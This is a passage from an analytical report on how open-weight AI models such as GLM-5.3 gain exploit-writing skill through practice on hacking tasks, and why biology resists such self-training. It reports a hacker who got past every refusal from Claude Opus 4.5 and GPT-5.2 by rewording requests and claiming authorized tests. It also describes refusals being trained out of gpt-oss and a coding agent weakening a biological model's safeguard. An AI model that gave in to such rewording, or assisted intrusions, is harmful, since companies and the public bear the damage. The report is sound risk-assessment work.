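GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Fable 5 score within three points of one another on DeepSWE, but their ExploitBench scores range from 32.2 to 78.0. Opus 4.8 is the weakest of the four at software engineering but beats Kimi K3 at exploits. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also tied on a general index, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

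GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model on Terminal Bench 3.0, a difficult test of command-line work, so some of its advantage over Kimi K3 may come from an ability to keep working through long tasks, which DeepSWE doesn't fully measure. But the results are hard to explain unless GLM-5.3 learned something specific to exploits. The most likely source is practice on hacking tasks, which Z.ai acknowledges using.

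### Abilities that testers failed to bring out

A low score can mean that a model lacks a skill, or that the tester didn't give it enough time, the right tools or enough encouragement to continue. AISI says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But the effect can be large. Kang, Gwon and Park roughly doubled the score of Xiaomi's model on some ExploitBench tasks just by keeping it from giving up. In the study of task lengths, giving GPT-5.3 Codex more tokens for tasks it had failed raised the length of task it could complete half the time from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

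CAISI's results count against one possible explanation for this, that GLM-5.2 already had most of GLM-5.3's exploit skill and the additional training mainly taught it to persist. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench with AutoNudge, a feature that presumably prompts a model to continue when it stops. The model still scored 21.4, slightly below the 24.4 in Z.ai's own test. Tripling the time on ExploitGym added only 10 tasks to GLM-5.2's total of 29, which left it far below GLM-5.3's two-hour total.

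Weak testing is a better explanation for part of the remaining gap between followers and leaders. The gap might shrink if outside testers put as much work into GLM-5.3 as its developer or a determined attacker would. It would not necessarily disappear, because closed models also benefit from better testing, and on ExploitGym they gained more from extra time than GLM-5.3 did.

### What Z.ai has not disclosed

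The evidence suggests that practice on hacking tasks was a major cause of GLM-5.3's improvement. Better coding probably helped, and distillation may have too, but the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. Xiaomi published its small student's scores before and after reinforcement learning, but Z.ai has not done so for GLM-5.3, and the technical report cited in GLM-5.3's model card is about GLM-5.

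Z.ai hasn't said how many hacking tasks the model practiced on, where they came from, whether any overlapped with the benchmarks, or how it checked success. The model may have earned rewards for capturing flags, which would have been direct practice at exploitation, or only for triggering flaws, in which case its exploit skills would have developed as a side effect. Both fit the description of practice in controlled environments, but the second would mean that a developer can get dangerous exploit skills from a much simpler verifier.

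It is also unclear where the model's imitation data came from. Z.ai could have used its own models' successful attempts, human examples, outputs from US models or all three. In its launch post, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company wrote, "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3." Any mixture of these sources would fit that description.

Z.ai's record of real discoveries doesn't settle the question either. The company says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity. According to noze, partner organizations submitted most of the entries in the public list. Without knowing what those partners contributed, outsiders can't tell how many of the flaws GLM-5.3 could have found alone.

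## Why does a biological protocol need a laboratory to confirm it?

A biological protocol needs a laboratory test because its success depends on materials, equipment and handling that the written steps only partly describe. In trials so far, language models have helped beginners much more with biology problems on a computer than with work in a laboratory. Both wrong advice from the models and beginners' lack of manual skill contribute to that difference.

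### What the written steps leave out

Correct instructions for growing ordinary human cells in a dish can work one month and fail the next because the materials differ, even if they look identical. The cells usually feed on serum, a liquid made from animal blood, and two bottles with the same label may contain different amounts of the substances that cells need. Enzymes can also lose strength if thawed and refrozen.

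Hand skill matters too, because even simple instructions, such as those for diluting a dye, take practice to follow accurately. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) first asked beginners to prepare 15 dilutions of a food dye, each within 5% of the correct concentration. So few succeeded at the start that, from the second day, the researchers let people move on if they came within 10%.

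Contamination can ruin otherwise good work. A mold spore from a sleeve can multiply in the warm liquid where the cells grow and overwhelm them within days. Some bacteria are too small to see with an ordinary laboratory microscope and change how the cells behave without killing them. The experiment then seems to have worked, but its results are wrong.

Other errors show only at the end of an experiment. In molecular cloning, a routine procedure, an experimenter joins pieces of DNA, puts the result into harmless bacteria, grows them overnight, extracts the DNA and has a machine read its sequence. If the experimenter chose a wrong piece, the bacteria may still grow normally, and the mistake appears only in the sequence.

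### What one failed experiment reveals

Suppose a correct protocol has 10 steps and a beginner carries out each one properly 90% of the time. The whole procedure then succeeds in 0.9^10, or about 35%, of attempts. A correct protocol would still fail six times in a row about 8% of the time, so a developer who used this beginner to test protocols would need seven straight failures to bring that chance below 5%. If wrong protocols never appear to work, the true positive rate is 35% and the false positive rate is zero, so reinforcement learning would keep about 35% of its signal.

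An expert who gets each step right 99% of the time would complete the procedure in 90% of attempts, so a single failure would be fairly strong evidence against the protocol. An experiment is therefore a much better way to verify a protocol when skilled people run it.

A failed experiment also doesn't identify the faulty step the way a sanitizer report does for a software crash. When cells die, the experimenter may have to run more tests to find out why, such as growing untreated cells from the same batch, and each test takes days.

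### Verdicts per month

A developer might run 10,000 software checks at once, each taking a minute, while a laboratory might run 100 week-long assays (laboratory tests that measure a result) at once. The last row of the table uses 25,088 attempts, the number in each training step of Xiaomi's main models.

| | Software checks | Laboratory assays |
|---|---|---|
| Running at once | 10,000 | 100 |
| Time for each | 1 minute | 7 days |
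| Verdicts in 30 days | 432 million | About 430 |
| Time to score 25,088 attempts | 3 minutes | 4.8 years |

The computers run 100 times as many tests at once and finish each one 10,080 times as fast, so they produce about a million times as many results. Expanding the laboratory to 10,000 assays at once would remove the factor of 100, but each assay would still take a week. Repeating every assay three times to allow for random failures would cut the original laboratory's output to about 143 protocols a month.

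Assays can measure how many cells survived or how much product formed, which gives a developer more information than a pass or fail result. But even if one assay gave as much information as 100 software checks, the computers would still provide about 10,000 times as much in total.

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, makes a similar comparison to mathematics. Checking a candidate solution there often costs almost nothing, and methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved results on problems open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

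### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the largest published trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off.

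After the dye task, participants tried to grow human cells, clone DNA, produce a harmless virus that makes cells glow green, and measure RNA. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The judges didn't know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks of cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four of those with language models (5.2%) and five of those without (6.6%) did so. The participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory in total.

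The models seem to have helped with smaller steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, though a difference this large could be chance (*P* = 0.059). The model group also succeeded about six days earlier. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The researchers also pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that language models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

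The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. With so few completions, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real project would require.

### Novices at a computer

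In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested beginners on eight sets of biology problems that needed no laboratory. Ten participants without a science or engineering background answered knowledge and troubleshooting questions, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds, usually did one longer task each that involved programming, using either language models or only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

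Language models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues report "4.16 times more accurate", which is the ratio of the odds. On one task that involved designing DNA fragments, the average score rose from 16.7% to 77.8%.

Beginners with models also beat experts who used only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. On most tests, however, the best model alone beat the beginners with models, so the beginners sometimes made the answers worse.

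Models helped on every test except a long virology task, where beginners scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Everyone had received the published paper describing the method, so models had less to add.

### Is physical work the obstacle?

The two trials used models from the same period, so the models' general ability is unlikely to explain the difference in results. Cell culture was the laboratory task where models showed the clearest benefit, and there they multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8, less than half the effect on the computer tasks. That fits the claim that physical work limits how much a model can help, but some of the gap may also arise because completing a sequence of experiments is a stricter test than answering one question.

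The results for individual laboratory tasks count against the simplest version of the claim. Cell culture depends heavily on clean handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the beginners without models managed it. Cloning required participants to work out which DNA pieces and chemicals they needed, and the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but those requests were no more likely to be correct.

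In a study for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague examined the trial's chat records. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reports that the models often gave incorrect advice, such as the wrong DNA fragments or the wrong method of joining them. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Repeating the trial with current models might therefore show a larger benefit, even if beginners were no better at the manual work.

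Some of the missing knowledge was still hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video can show how to hold a tube or what healthy cells look like. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

Other laboratory trials have been inconclusive. In 2025, Romero-Severson and colleagues tested ten beginners on getting bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, and found a benefit from language models too small to distinguish from chance. Trials with experts have mostly measured written plans. In 2026, Anthropic tested 33 biologists with doctorates. Those with models scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, but none of the plans was fully workable. No published trial appears to have compared experienced biologists doing laboratory work with and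 without language models.

That gap matters because experts can recognize bad advice and already have the manual skills that beginners lack. Working scientists' experience gives only indirect evidence. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

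### What question-and-answer tests measure

SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, the best-known test of practical biology knowledge. Its 322 questions cover problems that virologists face in the laboratory, and some include images. A typical question describes an experiment that went wrong and asks which explanations or remedies are correct. The test leaves out overtly hazardous material.

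Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every correct one. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten. A model that judged each of six statements correctly 90% of the time would get the whole question right only 53% of the time, so scores that look mediocre can reflect considerable knowledge.

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, experts scored 22.2% on average, while beginners scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with language models. In April 2026, SecureBio gave the full test to a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform biologists with doctorates at writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work.

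These tests compare a model's advice with an answer that experts have agreed on. They don't show whether someone could carry out the advice, or whether it would solve a problem the experts hadn't anticipated. By 2025, the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, yet models of that generation did not clearly increase completed work in Hong and colleagues' trial.

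Some newer tests use records from real laboratories. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks with raw data, because the images and charts in scientific papers seldom show the failed experiments and conflicting observations that are common in ordinary laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records that a laboratory had at 20 decision points and asked them what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right one to run next. The criteria were based on what the laboratory had decided, so an agent might have lost credit for proposing a different but equally good experiment.

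### How far behind are followers in biology?

The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, although they involved knowledge that someone could misuse.

Government tests provide little to check this against. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2, a closed model released about six months earlier, but that overall measure has no separate biology score. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than US models did, but that test didn't measure whether the answers were correct. The lag of four to seven months that AISI measured for open-weight models covers only hacking.

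Followers could plausibly be only months behind on biology questions. The answers are text, so a follower can learn them from scientific papers or from a teacher model that doesn't refuse, and it can practice on questions with known answers. But two models with similar scores may not be equally useful in a laboratory. One might fail on steps that the questions don't cover, or give advice that only an expert could use. Nobody has published a laboratory trial that compares beginners using a follower with beginners using a leading closed model.

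### Could advice be the scarce help?

A biologist might reply that people need help with troubleshooting. Published protocols and video demonstrations are easy to find, but it is hard to find an experienced colleague who can explain why an experiment failed. A model that provides such explanations could save someone weeks of work, even though it can't do the lab work itself. On this view, high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test are worrying in themselves.

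Hong and colleagues' results give this reply some support, since people with models got further through the steps, even though they didn't complete the core tasks more often. Rodriguez and colleagues' findings also support it, because if wrong advice held people back, better advice should help them.

How much an agent helps probably depends on the user. Reilly and colleagues found that a one-sentence hint could bring out knowledge that an agent had failed to apply when choosing the next experiment. An expert might know which hint to give, but a beginner probably wouldn't.

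The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* quotes Jasper Götting of SecureBio arguing that large laboratory trials cost millions and become outdated when the next models appear. Götting proposes a cheaper method, in which researchers record where a model's advice helped or misled people in one trial, then write test questions about the same problems. If the scores predicted the laboratory results, researchers could give later models just the questions. They would still need to check the prediction occasionally against new experiments, since a model might learn to answer the questions without becoming more useful.

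If the help people lack is advice, the slowness of experiments offers limited protection against follower models, because a follower can pass on existing troubleshooting knowledge without new experiments. It would need experiments only for remedies that nobody has tried.

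## Can simulators, answer keys or automated laboratories stand in for the experiment?

Simulators, answer keys and automated laboratories can stand in for parts of the experiment. A follower model can already practice answering biology questions, predicting some measurements and running biological software, because a computer can score all of these. But no substitute yet shows whether a new protocol will work in an ordinary laboratory.

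### Expert answer keys

The simplest substitute is a set of questions that experts have already answered. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested how capable such material could make a model. OpenAI was about to release the open-weight model gpt-oss and wanted to know what an attacker could turn it into. The researchers assumed an attacker who had good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch.

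The researchers trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and used reinforcement learning to make two specialized versions. The biology version practiced on questions with known answers and learned to look things up with a web browser. The hacking version practiced on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles.

Training raised biology scores more than hacking scores, although hacking had the better verifier. On one set of long biology questions, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version scored above the expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to browsing and the end of refusals. Neither helped with hacking, because the original model had never refused the hacking tests and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error.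 Without hints, every version of the model failed in all five simulated networks.

The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which domain is easier to learn through practice. Most of the hacking failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools or giving up too soon, and practice on 264 puzzles did little to fix these problems. Developers now have far more practice tasks and stronger models to start from. GLM-5.3's working exploits show that the poor hacking result of 2025 did not reflect a lasting limit.

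The biology version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even after extra practice. Wallace and colleagues made the practice problems by having o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into existing protocols, so they knew the answers in advance. This is much cheaper than asking experts. For a separate test, biologists with doctorates wrote up more than 100 protocols they had used themselves, and only 52 passed the quality checks. But nobody runs the altered protocols, so the answer key can't show whether an inserted error would really ruin the experiment.

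An answer key can also reward luck. A guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and when it is, training strengthens the reasoning that led to it. *DC-W2S* (2026) warns that biology models trained on final answers can reach the right answer through faulty logic, and proposes grading each step of the reasoning instead.

Past experiments can also provide an answer key. Biologists have published large collections of measurements showing how cells respond when a gene is altered. *PertMind* (2026) used such measurements as rewards to train a model, which could then also handle related biology tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for. This kind of key rests on real results and costs almost nothing to reuse, but it covers only experiments that somebody has already done.

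### Predictive models as verifiers

A computer can predict the result of an experiment that nobody has done. In *rbio1*, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues used such predictions to train a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-3B, on questions about whether turning down one gene in a certain type of cell would change the activity of another. In the main test, a simple neural network learned from real experiments on three types of cell and predicted the results for a fourth. The language model's reward was the probability that the network gave to the language model's answer. The researchers call this soft verification, because a real experiment would have given a 1 or a 0.

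The table compares the results with those of a model trained directly on experimental data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real effects that a model detects and the share of non-effects that it correctly rejects.

| Model | Real effects detected | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 52.9% | 48.5% | 52.2% |
| Trained on predictions | 80.7% | 9.8% | 85.5% |
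| Trained on experimental results | 82.7% | 6.1% | 88.3% |

Training on predictions worked nearly as well as training on experiments. But real effects were rare, about 14% of the questions judging from the published scores, so the difference in false alarms matters more than it seems to. When the model trained on predictions reported an effect, it was right about 57% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on experiments.

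The training took about 10 days on eight specialized chips and used at least 400,000 scored answers. A laboratory that produced 430 results a month would need more than 75 years to score that many.

However, the student also learns the neural network's mistakes, just as it would learn a teacher's mistakes from the teacher's grades. Real data can correct some of them. In a smaller experiment, training on either predictions or experimental results alone gave a balanced accuracy of about 80%, and training on a mixture gave 82.5%. The mixture may have covered more questions, which could explain part of the gain.

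Predicting how cells respond also remains difficult. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the competing models did not consistently beat naive baselines on every measure.

The student in *rbio1* had little chance to exploit the network's errors, because it could only answer yes or no. The danger is greater when a student proposes its own designs, because it may find ones that the simulator overrates, as in chemistry. Suppose each design's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. On average, half of the top-scoring design's lead over the average design will be error, and that share will stay the same even as trying more designs raises the top score.

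Developers can limit the damage from a simulator's errors. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to AI research, using predicted results to train a model that proposes experiments. It caps extreme predictions so that a few of them can't dominate the training. Occasional real experiments would be a stronger safeguard, because they could reveal the simulator's consistent errors.

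### Automated laboratories

A robot-run laboratory provides real results, and language models can learn something from them without any change to their parameters. Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues found in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (2026) that an agent made 53.4% more discoveries when it could read the results of earlier experiments than when it relied on its prior knowledge.

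OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a small test of this kind. GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine method for copying DNA in harmless bacteria, and people carried them out. They tried 44 variants of one step over five rounds, and each experiment took a day or two. The best variant, combined with a change to another step, produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original method from the same amount of DNA.

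The researchers had measured each variant only once during the search. When they retested the top eight, many showed smaller effects, as expected after picking the highest of many noisy scores. They also had a robot repeat one improved version. The robot measured a 2.13-fold gain over the standard method, close to the 2.39-fold gain people had measured, but its experiments produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the manual ones.

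In a larger experiment, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks (*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). They wanted to make a harmless glowing protein more cheaply in a mixture that contains the machinery of cells but no living cells. GPT-5 designed plates that each tested 78 mixtures four times. Robots combined the ingredients, usually left them for 20 hours and then measured the glow.

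After six rounds in six months, the best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best earlier recipe, and yielded 27% more. These costs cover the ingredients but not running the experiments. The number of mixtures is 29,527 in the paper's results section but more than 36,000 in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026).

GPT-5 wasn't responsible for all of the improvement. Before the fourth round, the researchers improved two of the main ingredients, gave GPT-5 internet access and showed it the paper that described the earlier recipe. Performance then jumped, but the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. In some rounds, the researchers also had another language model grade the designs before testing, but the better designs didn't clearly receive higher scores.

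Even a real measurement can be a proxy. The cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams of protein per liter in ordinary tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' small wells, probably because less oxygen reached it. Of the six best mixtures that Smith and colleagues list, the one with the highest average yield in the wells had the second-lowest yield in tubes. A model trained only on the robots' measurements might learn to make mixtures that suit the wells rather than ordinary tubes.

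Smith and colleagues' laboratory can produce enough data for reinforcement learning, as they say, but only for small training runs. Six months of results would supply about one training step for Xiaomi's main models. A run with 200 steps and 128 attempts per step would need 25,600 results, which the laboratory could provide. But the protein would take 20 hours to form at each step, so the run would last at least 167 days. The student might also learn little beyond that one task. When the researchers used one of their mixtures to make 12 other proteins, only six appeared in amounts visible on a standard test.

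Some developers have trained models on laboratory results. *Functional alignment of protein language models via reinforcement learning* used measurements of real proteins to train models that write protein sequences, and the models got better at designing proteins from five families. Lila Sciences, a US company, is building automated laboratories to train a general scientific model. The company has collected more than 10 trillion tokens of experimentally confirmed reasoning, according to Latent Space's *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center*. It made one measurement in materials science about 2,500 times faster, but its technology chief accepts that nobody can make cells build proteins faster.

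Automated laboratories are also inflexible. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, reports that experts think these laboratories can automate particular procedures but can't handle the range of work a human researcher does. The laboratories' conclusions can also be wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that the developers of A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, corrected their claims about what it had made and how much of it was new.

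### Practice on mathematics and code

A follower might not need a biology verifier if practice on mathematics and code also made it better at biology. This is plausible because finding out why an experiment failed involves ruling out explanations one by one, and analyzing the data often involves programming. To measure the effect, researchers would have to test a model's biology skills before and after training it only on mathematics and code. No published study appears to have done this.

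The nearest evidence comes from gpt-oss, for which OpenAI cut several biology pretraining datasets roughly in half as a precaution. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets, and found that the two did about equally well on biology tests. General ability may have made up for the missing data, or the remaining half may have been enough.

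Newer general models have also improved at biology. Teran reports that GPT-5.5 beat its predecessor on two tests of biological data analysis, and that Claude Mythos Preview solved 30% of a set of problems that a panel of experts couldn't solve. Because these tests require a lot of computer work, better coding probably helped. The developers may also have added biology material to the training, so we can't assume that all of the gain is spillover.

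Spillover probably helps less with facts that only an experiment can reveal. Istrate and colleagues found that a general model with 32 billion parameters predicted gene responses no better than one with 3 billion. Training the smaller model on experimental results made it much better at this than either general model.

### Coding agents and design software

As AI gets better at coding, more people can also use biological design software, such as programs that predict a protein's shape or propose new proteins. This software used to require considerable programming skill. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe agents that can do some design work on their own, which lets less experienced people use the software and experts test many more designs. They also found that an AI engineer with no background in biology could use a coding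 agent to weaken a safeguard in an open biological model, although they judged the resulting risk to be low.

A computer can check the step of running the software, but not the whole task. It can confirm that a program finished, that its output has the right format and that the program reproduces a known result. A follower model can practice this step without a laboratory, but passing these checks doesn't show that a new protein will work.

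Improving a project's software stage, which can be checked automatically, helps most where laboratory skill already exists. Suppose the software stage succeeds 20% of the time and a beginner completes the laboratory stage 10% of the time. The beginner then completes the whole project 2% of the time. If a better agent raises the software stage to 90%, the beginner's overall chance rises to 9%, and even perfect software could only raise it to 10%. For an expert who completes the laboratory stage 80% of the time, the same agent raises the overall chance from 16% to 72%.

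Coding agents could also help people build new design software, but data may limit how much they can help. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 today. The public collection of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades to assemble.

### What a follower could practice today

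| Part of the work | Source of the signal | Can a follower practice it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions and finding errors in written protocols | Answer keys | Yes, but the keys contain only existing knowledge |
| Predicting how genes respond | Past measurements and predictive models | Yes, most reliably for cells like those already measured |
| Running design software and analyzing data | The programs' output | Yes |
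| Improving one automated procedure | Robots' measurements | Slowly, with access to a suitable laboratory |
| Getting a new protocol to work at an ordinary bench | New experiments by skilled people | Not on a useful scale |

Better simulators would add most to this list if they stayed accurate for unfamiliar cells and designs, where a follower most needs an independent check. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) tests this by asking models to predict responses in cell types absent from their training data.

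More flexible laboratories would make it possible to automate the physical work. Companies can already buy automated laboratories. Chowdhry reports in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site* that the drug company Novo is buying one from Ginkgo. Teran expects that within two to five years, biological models may design molecules, have them tested and retrain on the results in a continuous automated cycle. Such a system might also remove the need for human laboratory skill.

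Published data could matter sooner than simulators or automated laboratories. A large public record of failed experiments and their confirmed causes would give every follower a better answer key for troubleshooting. Any follower can copy a public dataset or simulator and practice against it at little cost, whereas an automated laboratory mainly benefits whoever controls it.

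## Are the domains where followers can train themselves the most dangerous ones?

The domains where followers can train themselves are probably not the most dangerous ones, if "most dangerous" means the worst that could happen. The deadliest harm that AI could help people cause is probably biological, and followers can't yet practice whole biological projects without a laboratory. This is only partly reassuring, because a follower can become dangerous by copying alone, and hacking can do great damage even if it isn't the worst case.

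### The reassuring argument

Someone who thinks that self-training followers are a limited threat could argue as follows:

1. The worst harm that a model could help someone cause is biological.
2. Only a slow physical experiment can show whether a biological protocol works.
3. Followers therefore can't train themselves toward the worst harm.

Even if all of this is true, followers could still be very dangerous. Ruling that out would also require showing that followers can become dangerous only by training themselves, and that lesser harms don't matter much.

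### Is the worst harm biological?

A biological attack could do far more harm than a cyberattack. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic led to about 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, and a deliberately released pathogen might spread as widely. One of the costliest cyberattacks so far was NotPetya, malicious software that Russia aimed at Ukraine in 2017 and that spread around the world. A White House assessment put the damage at about $10 billion, nearly all of it financial.

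AI is far more likely to be misused for hacking than for making biological weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. According to the same report, it is hard to tell how much the practical difficulty of making biological weapons still holds people back.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity and biology experts how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if a language model could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the experts expected that to happen after 2030, but SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by 2025.

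The study didn't ask about cyberattacks, but we can make a rough comparison in dollars. An extra 1.2% chance each year of 100,000 deaths is 1,200 expected deaths a year. US agencies typically value preventing one death at around $10 million, so the added risk is equivalent to about $12 billion in damage a year, slightly more than NotPetya caused. If AI caused one additional cyberattack of that size every year, the two harms would be about equal on average. But 100,000 deaths is the minimum in the forecast, and an epidemic as deadly as COVID-19 would kill about 150 times as many people, so the biological figure could be much too low.

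The forecasts are also uncertain. The experts were guessing about events so rare that nobody can check how accurate the guesses were, and they answered before Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no clear increase in completed work. Some of them might now give less weight to a test score.

Cyber harm could also exceed anything in the historical record. A single flaw in very common software exposes all its users at once, and the weaknesses in internet cryptography that AI found in 2026 could have effects at least as broad. Still, it is hard to describe a plausible cyberattack that would kill millions. The worst possible harm is probably biological, but such an event is unlikely, while hacking is already causing harm.

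### How much of biology resists checking?

According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025), hacking differs from other fields where people expect high risk from AI in that it is entirely digital and has a "tight feedback loop" with AI training. Biology lacks such a loop for the result that matters most, a new protocol that works in an ordinary laboratory.

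However, a follower can already practice answering questions, running design software and predicting some measurements. These skills could be enough help for someone who has a laboratory and knows how to use it. The claim that biology is hard to check automatically is therefore stronger for beginners, who need help with every step, than for experts, who may need help only with the steps that a computer can check.

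It also concerns only one way of learning. A follower can learn biology from textbooks, scientific papers and a teacher's answers without testing anything. If SaferAI is right that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading models in biology, followers have probably passed the level that the Forecasting Research Institute asked about.

### The danger threshold

The danger threshold is the lowest level of ability at which a model gives a particular type of attacker substantial help in causing a particular harm. It can be much higher for a sophisticated crime than for a common one. It also depends on the attacker, since a novice may need much more help than an expert.

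If the threshold is below the level of the answers a follower's teacher gives, the follower can reach it by imitation, and a verifier makes little difference to whether the follower becomes dangerous. If the threshold is higher, because the teacher refuses to help or can't, the follower has to learn from something else, such as a verifier or existing publications.

| | A computer can check success | Only an experiment can check success |
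|---|---|---|
| **The teacher shows enough** | Routine break-ins at ordinary companies | Troubleshooting of established laboratory methods |
| **The teacher doesn't show enough** | Exploits for well-defended browsers | A pathogen with properties that nobody has tested |

One hacking case is an example of a low threshold in a checkable domain. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes how a hacker in Ethiopia used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker's instructions were often vague, and Claude filled in the rest by looking for weaknesses, writing exploit code and collecting data. The hacker claimed to be doing authorized security tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got past every refusal by rewording the request.

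In this case, the teachers showed nearly everything an attacker needed. Uren thinks the hacker could now get the same results from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a personal computer. A follower could have learned these skills by copying, so the harm could have happened even without hacking verifiers.

Browser exploits have a higher threshold, and the leading companies' restrictions leave a follower few good examples to copy. Even so, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits about four months later, probably in large part because it practiced on hacking tasks. Self-training matters most in cases like this, because the leading companies withhold the skill and a computer can check it.

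In laboratory troubleshooting, imitation might be enough even though checking is slow. The leading models readily generate explanations of why an ordinary cell culture might have died, and a follower can copy them. Some of the same advice would apply to dangerous work, but it isn't known whether such advice is enough to cross a danger threshold. The laboratory trial suggests that it usually wasn't for beginners using the models of mid-2025, and there is no comparable trial for trained biologists.

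The reassuring argument works best for a new pathogen, such as one altered to spread more easily. Teachers refuse to help, and publications don't contain the results of experiments that nobody has done. A follower's designs would be guesses until someone tested them, and the tests would be slow and dangerous. A state with its own laboratories could run them, but it would then rely on its scientists at least as much as on the model.

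The argument therefore covers only one of the four cases well. It still has some value, because that case has the largest possible harm. But a known pathogen could also kill many people, and an attacker might need only established methods to use one.

Thresholds can also move. Every fix to a browser raises the ability needed to attack it, so a follower that only copied last year's exploits would fall behind. A follower with a verifier can adapt to the new version. In biology, the threshold is more likely to fall over time, as publications accumulate and companies sell equipment and services that are easier to use.

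### What GLM-5.3 did to Firefox

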